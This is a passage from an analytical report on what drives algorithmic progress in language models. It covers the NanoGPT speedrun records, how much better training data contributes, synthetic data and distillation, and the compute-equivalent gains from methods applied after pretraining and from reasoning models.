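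Davidson's point is strong for ideas like the transformer, which beat its rival even in the smallest runs that Gundlach's team tried. A researcher who plotted a few of those runs would have seen the gap widening. The point is much weaker for an idea that does worse in small runs, since researchers have little reason to keep scaling up a method that loses at every size they can test.

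## What do the records of a public training contest show?

Swap experiments cover only the innovations that somebody thought to test. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to a complete list because everyone who sets a record publishes their code. By METR's classification, deep ideas account for about 11% of the contest's speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and ideas that originated in the contest account for about 14%. In the swap experiments, new methods accounted for 72% or more. Much of the gap arises because the contest began with a transformer.

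### How the speedrun works

Contestants train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The baseline was Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. His replication took 45 minutes to train, and Keller Jordan founded the contest to beat that time.

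According to a copy of the contest's page in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change almost anything, including the architecture, the optimiser and the amount of text, but not the stream of tokens. In January 2025, when the record was just under three minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a more efficient tokenizer, but the run didn't count.

Each record starts from the code of an earlier one and runs on the same type of hardware. The first two improvements cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4 and then to 24.9, which are speedups of 1.43x and 1.26x, or 1.81x in total. Because the individual speedups multiply to the total, there is no unexplained remainder like the one in the longer histories. The log shares still depend on the order of the improvements, but here that is the order in which people made them.

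Small steps are hard to measure, though. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026), a study of how such contests should pay contributors, counted 92 records by August 2026. The median record improved on the previous one by 1.2%. A follow-up by METR (2026) describes a typical case. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next contestant could only reproduce it at 86.74. The new code took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, so the maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the official time. The 0.64-second discrepancy between machines was larger than the improvement.

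### A new optimiser, a new library and a changed number

The contest's best-known product is Muon, the optimiser that Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced in the third record. Much of a network consists of matrices of parameters, and each training step computes a change to every matrix, which may push much harder in some directions than in others. This change equals U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of the push in each direction. Muon drops S and applies roughly U × Vᵀ instead, so that all directions get about the same push.

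Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead uses five rounds of matrix multiplication, known as a Newton–Schulz iteration, which bring the strengths to between about 0.7 and 1.1. The iteration adds less than 2% to the training time, but the model needs about a third less text to reach the target. In the contest, Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers later used it for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and, according to NVIDIA, GLM-5.

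In record 12, by contrast, a contestant replaced the model's attention code with FlexAttention, a newly released part of the programming library PyTorch that turns a short description of an attention pattern into fast code. The time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a larger proportional gain than Muon's. METR describes this as essentially a migration to somebody else's library, although the record also increased the amount of text the model could process at once from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000.

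Record 18 comes closest to pure tuning. A function limits the size of the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and a contestant lowered that limit from 30 to 15, which cut the time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. Even such steps are rarely as simple as their descriptions. When Zanolini and Le compared the code of successive records, they found none that had changed only numbers.

### METR's classification

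By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. A METR researcher reviewed the code changes with the help of the AI tool Claude Code and labeled each record by the depth of its idea and where the idea came from.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopted widely | Muon |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Giving the model extra signals for pairs of adjacent tokens |
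| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases |
| Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading PyTorch |
| Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Paired Head Attention, a new form of attention |
| Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A pattern of skip connections from an older network design, the U-net |
| Imported | A technique taken directly from a paper or library | The FlashAttention 3 library |

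Imported ideas contributed a gain of 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ideas 1.6x. These gains multiply to about 32x, close to the total of 31x. On a log scale, their shares are about 55%, 32% and 14%.

METR credits shallow and moderate ideas with 21x. If that figure is also a multiplier, deep ideas and breakthroughs gave the remaining 1.5x, which is about 11% of the total speed-up on a log scale. If it instead means 21 parts out of 31, their share is 32%. The first reading is more likely, because METR presents depth and provenance in the same way, as cumulative speed-ups, and the provenance figures only make sense as multipliers. It also leaves a plausible amount for the deep ideas other than Muon. Muon's record gave a 1.26x speed-up, so the others would have contributed about 1.17x.

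Inventions accounted for a larger share of the gain over time. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, and it contributed about 9% of the gain in that period on a logarithmic scale. After that, a third of the records were inventions. If Muon accounts for 1.26x of the 1.6x total gain from inventions, the later inventions gave about 1.27x, roughly a third of the 2.1x improvement after record 20 on the same scale. The early contestants were mostly catching up with published research, and once they had used most of it, they had to invent more themselves. The later share is probably the better guide for forecasting progress by developers already at the frontier.

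These percentages depend heavily on a few labels. Counting the FlexAttention record as deep would double the share of deep ideas, from 11% to about 22%. It is also debatable whether Muon was an invention. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had already suggested the Newton–Schulz iteration for an older optimiser, Shampoo, and many of Muon's other details came from Jordan's work on an earlier speedrun for image recognition. Labelling Muon an adaptation would halve the invented share, to about 7%.

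METR's count also stops at record 77, before a burst of progress. Within five months, by August 2026, the record time had more than halved to 0.665 minutes (40 seconds). One of the last ten records improved the time by over 20%, the first gain that large since FlexAttention. The deep share over the whole contest would be about 9% if all the gains after record 77 came from shallow or moderate ideas, and 27% if they all came from deep ones.

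### Sorting by component

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known improvements, sorts the first 21 records by the part of the system that changed. The log shares below are calculated from the official times, which fell from 45 to 2.93 minutes over those records.

| Category | Speed-up | Log share |
|---|---|---|
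| Architecture | 2.33x | 31% |
| Embeddings | 1.87x | 23% |
| Attention mechanism | 1.62x | 18% |
| Optimiser | 1.41x | 13% |
| Parallelisation | 1.16x | 5% |
| Data type (lower-precision numbers) | 1.14x | 5% |
| Framework (upgrading PyTorch) | 1.09x | 3% |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 1.07x | 3% |

Tuning's share is only 3% largely because of how record 2 was classified. The record is listed on the contest's page as "Tuned learning rate & rotary embeddings", and Zhao and colleagues filed it under embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens and their positions). They also list a doubled batch size and a new learning-rate schedule among its code changes. Filing the record under tuning instead would raise tuning's share to 16% and lower that of embeddings from 23% to 10%.

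Like record 2, many other records combine several changes. Zanolini and Le found that 36 of the 92 records describe two or more distinct changes. The largest step among the first 21 records, a 1.47x gain in record 5, combined four. Dividing such a gain among its changes would require new training runs, so any classification of whole records has to assign the whole gain to one category.

Hans Gundlach, who led the swap experiments, also sorted the records by component in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He asked Claude to choose the most representative category for each record, spot-checked the answers, and found that architecture had contributed the most. Architecture here includes changes such as different activation functions or skip connections. None of them is as big a change as replacing recurrent networks with transformers, so new methods could account for little of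 the progress even though architecture contributed the most.

Gundlach then asked how much of the time saved came from doing less arithmetic. He had Claude and another AI tool, Codex, estimate the FLOPs used for each record, and concluded that everything else, such as faster code and better use of the chips, had sped up training by only about 1.1x over the whole contest. The contest's page allows a rough check. By early 2025, training took one-fifteenth of the baseline's time and used about one-fourteenth as many tokens of text, which leaves a factor of about 1.1x if the arithmetic per token stayed about the same.

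That factor is a net figure. Upgrading PyTorch and spreading Muon's calculations across the chips together gave a 1.27x speedup, and neither reduced the arithmetic needed to train the model. Other changes must have made the chips less productive, or the FLOP estimates are off. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by a leading contributor, attributes a larger share of the gains in summer 2025 to engineering. Its rough estimates add up to 9 seconds saved by engineering and 19 by changes to the model and its training.

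If Gundlach is right, most of the speedrun's gain came from needing less computation, so the hardware ceiling that Byrnes stressed hardly matters there. It may have mattered more before 2024, because the contest's baseline already ran on highly optimised software. Gundlach's comparison of the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2024 leaves about 2.25x for software optimisation, but he considers the data too noisy to rule out a negligible effect.

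The contest also suggests that the swap experiments missed some refinements. Gundlach treats the baseline as roughly GPT-2's 2019 method and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives 1.61x a year, or about 6.8x for 2019 to 2023. The swap experiments found 2.85x for the same four years. He thinks the experiments probably left out some innovations, but also that some of the contest's tricks work only on small models or are tuned too closely to its one target. If the missing innovations explain most of the gap, refining known methods contributed more to progress than the swap experiments showed.

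### Minutes or logarithms

Zanolini and Le calculated how a fixed sum would have been split among the contributors who set the records. Paying for each second saved would have given the first ten improvements 85% of the money. Basing payment on the logarithm of the time would have given them 43%, and paying the same amount for every improvement would have given them 11%.

The choice can also reverse the order of individual innovations. The next table applies the first two rules to the 77 records that METR classified.

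| Record | Time before and after, in minutes | Share of minutes saved | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: learning rate and rotary embeddings | 45 → 31.4 | 31% | 10% |
| 3: Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 15% | 7% |
| 12: FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 5% | 10% |
| 18: lower limit on scores | 3.57 → 3.4 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Muon cut training time by three times as many minutes as FlexAttention did, because it came when training still took half an hour. Measured in the logarithm of training time, FlexAttention's reduction was about one and a half times as large as Muon's. The logarithmic comparison is more useful for forecasting.

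Neither rule deals with later work that builds on an innovation. Record 4 improved Muon, and record 6 spread Muon's calculations over the eight chips. Counting both as part of Muon raises its gain from 1.26x to 1.63x and its log share from 7% to 14%. Zanolini and Le found that 11 later records changed Muon, 10 of them by other contributors. Some of these changes might have been useless without Muon, but the researchers didn't test whether the later code would work without it.

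### Borrowed ideas and failed ones

METR's "imported" label means only that an idea was not new to the speedrun. Rotary embeddings and the other techniques that contestants took from papers were new when researchers first proposed them. A history of the whole field would have to classify each import by what it was at its origin. Some would count as new methods, while others, like the PyTorch upgrade, would still count as efficiency gains. The 14% for inventions therefore covers only ideas that were new to the contest, a much narrower category than new methods. Counting every adaptation as new too would raise it to 45%.

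The label can also mislead in the other direction, because some of the contest's inventions may already be known inside the leading AI companies. Many of the improvements that the contributor described in 2025 had not appeared anywhere else in public, but he expected those companies' research to be well ahead of his. He didn't work in AI and had been studying language models in his free time for six months.

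Published records also leave out the ideas that failed. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 140 hours on improvements that totalled 9.8%, and most of that time went into approaches that didn't work. Paired Head Attention came out of three days in which its inventor tried about 30 ideas. Another record took about 25 hours, 20 of them spent mostly on failed ideas.

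METR used an AI model to estimate how long each record would have taken. By these estimates, an invented change took roughly eight times as much work per 1% of speed-up as an imported one. If that were right, contestants would have spent about twice as many hours on inventions as on imports, for a quarter of the speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale.

However, the factor of eight deserves little trust. METR told the model that invented techniques need more exploration than imported ones, so the result partly repeats that assumption. The interviews don't support the factor either. Among the six records, the only one METR labelled as imported took 16 hours for a 0.3% gain, or more than 50 hours per 1%, while Paired Head Attention took 28 hours for 3.1%, or about 9 hours per 1%. Six records are far too few to establish the opposite pattern, but they show how poorly finished code reflects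 the work behind it. For another record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated 7.

### A small transformer from the start

Some of the contest's gains may not carry over to larger models. Jordan doubts that methods which impose extra structure on the network, such as the limit on raw scores in record 18, will scale. In October 2024, he applied the contest's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a standard test at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's replication. At that time, the contest's small model trained about 3.5 times faster than its baseline. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a good part of the gain carried over.

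The contest leaves little room for a change of paradigm, which is a more serious limitation of the ratio. The rules allow other architectures, but a replacement for the transformer would have to beat it immediately, on a small model, in a run that now lasts less than a minute. Training a model to reason would not help, because the contest measures only how well the model predicts web text.

The records also don't include the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues' extended curves imply a gain of roughly 100x from that switch for runs of about the contest's size (10¹⁸ FLOPs). If the contest had started with an LSTM and the switch had been one of its records, the share of deep ideas would have been about 62% instead of 11%.

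## Where does better training data belong in the split?

The speedrun and the swap experiments both hold the training text fixed, so neither measures how much better text helps. In practice, developers change their data all the time, and most estimates of total algorithmic progress include the resulting gains. Better data is therefore a third possible source of that progress, alongside new methods and refinements of known ones. A two-way split hides the contribution of data because it has to count those gains as either new methods or refinements.

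Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides improvements in data into quantity (more text of the same kind), quality (text that teaches the same skills better) and coverage (text about skills that were missing before). Filtering out bad web pages and paying experts for worked solutions both raise quality. Forethought finds it quite plausible that better quality accounts for a large part of the measured efficiency gains.

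### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is data progress. Epoch AI calls his argument the best it knows of for that position. Millidge wants forecasters to model data as a separate term alongside compute and algorithms. He thinks few recent changes to algorithms had a massive effect. His main exception is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which depends on having the right data. He considers fine-grained experts and the Muon optimizer minor by comparison.

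Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. The two have nearly the same architecture, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, where Llama 2 would probably do better.

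The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was also bigger. Millidge also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. But spending on data doesn't show how much it improved the models, and he grants that developers spend much more on compute. He presents his argument as an impression from working in the field, and suggests testing it by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

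### Seven recipes and seven datasets

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. They then trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets.

The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the changes include better optimisers, rotary position encoding and new forms of normalisation. The datasets start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered from scrapes of the whole web with far more sophisticated methods.

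Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance of parameters and training text. All runs used the same tokenizer, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for most recipes. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because some datasets are easier to predict than others, so losses on the models' own training data aren't comparable. The compute-equivalent gains below are therefore for reaching a given OLMES score rather than a given loss.

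At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data gave a 12.0x gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain and recipes for about 34%.

The result depends on which dataset represents each year. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also warn against concluding that research on models mattered less. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, help that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs hardly needs.

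### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. If the gains were independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x. But Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, and found a joint improvement of 1.57x a year, or only about 15x over six years. Their one-standard-deviation range, 1.49x to 1.65x a year, implies 11x to 20x over six years, still far below 44x.

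The evidence for independence comes from benchmark scores. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and fitted a formula in which each score is an average plus a model effect plus a data effect. The formula explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which are hard to separate because they trained each combination only once.

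When effects add up in scores, their compute gains multiply only if every combination's score rises by the same number of points, b, with each tenfold increase in compute. A lead of d points then corresponds to a compute gain of 10^(d/b), so adding two leads multiplies their gains.

In an invented example, the old recipe on old data scores 40 at some level of compute. Better data adds 6 points, a better recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If b = 6, meaning the score rises by 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, then better data reaches 40 with 10x less compute, and the better recipe with about 3.2x less. If b is also 6 for the combination, it needs about 32x less, the product of the two gains. But if the combination's score rises by 9 points per tenfold increase, it needs only 10x less compute to reach 40, the same gain as from better data alone.

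In that example, the scores add up at one level of compute but not at a tenth of that level. Patel and Han tested independence at only one level. A formula can also fit 49 combinations well on average but fit the two extreme ones poorly, and the joint gain depends only on those two.

If the joint gain is 15x, each improvement's share depends on which one we count first. In the table, we assume that both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe on 2019 data.

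| How we divide the 15x | Data | Model recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 92% | 8% |
| Recipes first | 52% | 48% |
| Average of both orders | 72% | 28% |
| Separate gains scaled down in proportion | 66% | 34% |

Data accounts for more than half in every row, so the main finding holds despite the overlap, at least for small models and these benchmarks. But the overlap makes "two thirds" much less precise than it sounds. Gundlach's team found a similar overlap among changes to the model alone.

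### Smaller estimates of the data gain

The 12x is large compared with the estimate of 3x or less in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That estimate is based on a 2024 comparison of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, in which the makers of DCLM-Baseline, a new dataset, claimed a 10x gain. Gundlach's team also cites Patel and Han for the possibility that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb have a larger effect.

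The difference matters even for a history that starts before the transformer. If we add a data gain of 3x to the 3,360x that the swap experiments accounted for, the transformer's log share falls from 72% to 64%. Adding 12x lowers it to 55%. (This mixes gains in loss with gains in benchmark scores, so it is only a rough guide.)

Gundlach has separately used Karpathy's replications of GPT-2 to estimate the gain from better training data. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched that model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This suggests that better data reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of three to four. The same comparison for the smallest GPT-2 suggests a factor of about ten.

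Gundlach credits only part of this to better text. OpenAI probably went through its small dataset about ten times and chose a poor balance between parameters and data, while the replications mostly trained on each text only once. He suspects that better quality at a fixed dataset size gave only a 2x to 4x gain, and that better quality and better use of data together gave around 10x or more at some scales. This made him more sceptical that most progress is data progress, and he now thinks how developers use data matters more than the data itself.

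Gains from better use of data overlap with gains that other estimates already count, such as the Chinchilla correction. Crediting Chinchilla with 3.7x and also including Gundlach's 10x for data would count part of the same improvement twice.

Repeated text can't explain much of Patel and Han's 12x, though. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. Their larger figure more likely comes from the newer dataset, the different benchmarks, or both.

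### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Karpathy's later project nanochat offers another rough check. It matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold fall might break down:

| Source | Factor | Log share without hardware |
|---|---|---|
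| Cheaper hardware | 6x | |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 35% |
| Optimizations for the particular hardware and setup | 2.5x | 20% |
| Better data | 8x | 45% |

The factors multiply to exactly 600, but only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend. Byrnes offers the rest as a plausible story and says he didn't check it in detail. He is very confident that data played a major role, because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu and the tasks test knowledge and reasoning.

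A disagreement in the comments under Byrnes's post shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and algorithms when both change. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two families of open models from 2023 needed to reach the same HellaSwag score. A commenter cited this as a large gain in efficiency without distillation or synthetic data, though he found no obvious algorithm behind it. Byrnes replied that Gopher had about 20 times as much text from books. Either the data or the algorithms could explain the gain, since nobody has trained a model with Gopher's recipe on the other models' data.

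### Loss and benchmarks give different answers

Most of the larger gains from data were measured on benchmarks, while the 22,000x total and the swap experiments use loss. This caused confusion when some readers took the swap experiments as evidence about data. One cited them to support the view that data drives progress, and another pointed out that a naive reading of the unexplained remainder would limit the gain from data to about 3x. A coauthor replied that the team had never claimed that data explains the remainder or improvements in capabilities more broadly. The relation between loss and useful abilities isn't well understood.

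A dataset can be better by one of the two measures and worse by the other. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied a common filter. A developer trains a classifier to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text, then keeps only the web pages that score highest. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly selective versions of the same web data. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most of the high-quality collections, loss on the collection itself eventually got worse, and in some cases it ended up worse than with no such filter. The same filter can therefore have a compute-equivalent gain above 1 on a benchmark and below 1 on loss.

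Nait Saada and colleagues explain that the classifier tends to select pages that differ from ordinary web text, and these don't necessarily resemble the whole high-quality collection. The pages it keeps happen to suit the benchmarks.

Developers can also deliberately choose training data to raise benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that keeps web pages similar to the practice questions of ten benchmarks. The filter gave gains of 2.1x over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7x over unfiltered data. When the researchers selected data for 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, so the gain didn't come entirely from matching the data to the tested benchmarks. However, models trained on data selected for the original ten lost some broader abilities.

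Leaked test questions could inflate the gains further. *Gaperon* (2025) reports a test in which researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four quality classifiers. The paper argues that the DCLM classifier in particular will raise the share of leaked questions in the data it selects.

Gundlach accepts that data may account for most progress on specialised benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Millidge's claim is therefore more plausible for the abilities companies advertise than for the loss researchers usually measure.

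### Filtering helps less at scale, but synthetic data may help more

Patel and Han suspect that their data gains would shrink in larger models. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, and strict filtering leaves too little good text for a very large training run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already shown that the right amount of filtering depends on the compute budget, because the best data loses value quickly when it is repeated in training.

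In the benchmark-matching study, the best filter kept the top 3% of the data at 10²⁰ FLOPs but the top 30% at 10²³. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether large models need filters at all by comparing a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with five filtered versions. The unfiltered sample was the worst with little compute but the best with a lot, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order.

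For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered data would beat using a standard filter once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs they cite for the largest current pretraining runs, so filters will remain useful for some time. But a 12x gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOPs does not reliably predict the gain at 10²⁶.

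Synthetic rewrites, which a language model produces by turning web pages into formats such as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, show the opposite trend. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, varied the share of rewrites in the training text and counted the compute used to produce them as part of the budget. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 32% at 10²² FLOPs. For mathematics and code, it reached 100% within the range they tested. The best share rises partly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the trained model grows.

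### Is better data a new method?

Filtering looks like refinement, because the developer trains the same kind of model in the same way, on a better selection of text from the same web. All the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are collections of existing text, so their 12x gain belongs with the efficiency gains. New methods can then account for at most 34% of the total, and probably much less, since most of the changes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 were refinements too.

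Synthetic data is harder to classify. Forethought distinguishes extracting quality that already exists, in web pages or experts' heads, from constructing data better than anything people have produced. The second is closer to a new method. A commenter under Byrnes's post cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from games against itself. Those games were training data, but a better algorithm produced them, so he would count the whole gain as algorithmic.

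Rewriting web pages is a less clear case, because the gain might come from a stronger model's knowledge. In the main experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the rewriting model had about ten times the training compute of the largest model they trained. So they ran a second experiment, with only 5 billion tokens of web text, where the rewriter was the same size as the new model and had learned from the same text. Adding rewrites still beat the best run on the original text alone. That gain can't have come from a stronger model, which makes rewriting look more like a method in its own right.

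Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher, so the size of the efficiency gain depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than 30x if the teacher's training is left out. If the teacher is trained solely to produce one small model, the total is about 103% of BERT's training compute, so distillation saves nothing.

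Distillation can also spread gains from other sources to smaller models. Byrnes believes it is the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year, since better large models keep producing better small ones. The commenter objected that inventing distillation gives a large gain only once. They can both be right, in which case the later gains should be credited to whatever improved the larger models. Distillation probably doesn't explain all the fast estimates of training progress, because some of the underlying studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

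This choice can change which side of the ratio is larger. As an illustration, the table assumes that half of the data gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from synthetic data, and applies that share to Patel and Han's separate gains and to Byrnes's breakdown without hardware. The share is invented, since Patel and Han used no synthetic data.

| What counts as a new method | Patel and Han's gains | Byrnes's breakdown |
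|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 33% | 23% |
| Changes to models and learning algorithms only | 34% | 35% |
| Both | 67% | 58% |

New methods account for less than half of progress in the first two rows and more than half in the last, even though the measured gains are the same. Leading companies now use a lot of synthetic data, but they don't publish how much of their progress comes from it.

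## Can new abilities be measured as efficiency?

Every share so far is based on compute-equivalent gains, which assume that the old method could match the new one with enough compute. That isn't always true, since a model that only writes text can't run a program or look up today's news, no matter how much compute is used to train it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated gains for methods that developers apply after pretraining. It gave no figure for many of the programs that turn a language model into an agent, because a bare model can't do an agent's tasks at all.

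A method's share of the total log gain can't be calculated when its own gain is undefined, as it is for the advances that are most clearly new abilities. As the method's gain grows towards infinity, its share approaches 100%, whatever else improved. Researchers who leave the method out because they can't measure it effectively count its share as 0%.

Very large finite gains can also be misleading. As in the data experiments, a lead of d points is worth a gain of 10^(d/b), where b is the number of points that tenfold more compute adds. When b is small, the gain becomes enormous. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM trained further on scientific papers. It answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer. On this formula, its gain over plain PaLM was 12x on a set of science and mathematics questions, but 1,200,000x on MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Davidson and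 colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high.

### Easy and hard targets

The measured gain depends on the target, even when every gain is finite. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimated how quickly the compute needed for image classification fell, using five accuracy targets. The last column converts the paper's halving times into yearly gains.

| Target accuracy | Halving time | Gain per year |
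|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000x |

The halving times differ roughly tenfold, but growth compounds, so the yearly gains differ far more. Epoch AI explains that early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to explain almost everything.

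The study's fitted formula shows how a target can move out of reach. It treats accuracy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one of which rises with compute and the other with data. For 2012 algorithms and the standard 1.28 million training images, the central estimate of the data number is about 0.86. Reaching 80% would then take about 100,000 times the compute of AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, and no amount of compute would reach 88%. (These figures extend the formula far beyond its data, and the ceiling itself could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%.)

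A new method can also look worse than the old one when the target is easy. The study cites an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy shrank a modern vision transformer to the compute of a 1989 network. It performed poorly, with an efficiency gain below 1x at that scale.

### Pricing methods used after pretraining

Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains without running any experiments, usually by finding published results in which a small model that used a new method beat a larger one that didn't. For example, on one set of mathematics problems, prompting the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM to reason step by step helped it more than growing it to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 9 times as much compute, and the gain was about 9x.

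Most of the methods had gains above 5x, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI later summarised the typical range as 5x to 30x. That range partly reflects the model sizes that companies happened to release. For example, 9x and 67x are size ratios between versions of PaLM, and 26x and 130x are size ratios between versions of GPT-3. When a small model beat the largest one available, the researchers could only report a lower bound. The range also excludes every method whose gain they couldn't define, so it probably understates the more qualitative advances.

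A method's gain also varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's InstructGPT was trained on human demonstrations and ratings. Its estimated gain was more than 3,900x at following instructions, more than 130x on three language benchmarks, and nothing on many others. The largest figure is based on human judges' preferences, which the training directly aimed to satisfy. That figure exceeds the entire 3,360x gain that the swap experiments accounted for in pretraining up to 2023.

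These methods usually use less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, but some greatly increase the compute needed for each answer. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model chose the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model, for a gain of more than 26x, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the small model. If compute per answer is proportional to model size, that is about seven times what the large model would have used. With answers of about 200 tokens, the extra compute would cancel the saving in training compute after roughly 700 million questions, so whether this was an efficiency gain depends on how much the model is used.

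### The gain from reasoning models

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same unit to models that learn to reason at length before answering. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used it to estimate how much pretraining compute would produce the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

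On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain from reasoning was about 9x. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave gains between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Ho and Berg thought the gain from reasoning was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer. That comparison is consistent with the statistical estimates of 7x to 10x for the transformer, but not with the 352x from the swap experiments. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

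They also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of thinking for longer. They assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared both with a version of 3.7 that had extra time to think. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3x each if the total is 10x.

However, Claude 3.7 already wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor without extra reasoning, so part of the gain credited to training also came from longer answers. *How well does RL scale* attributes most of the improvement to longer reasoning. An earlier analysis by the same author compared the two Claude models at equal answer lengths. On difficult school mathematics, training added 6 percentage points, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. Across the three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63%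 to 92% of the improvement.

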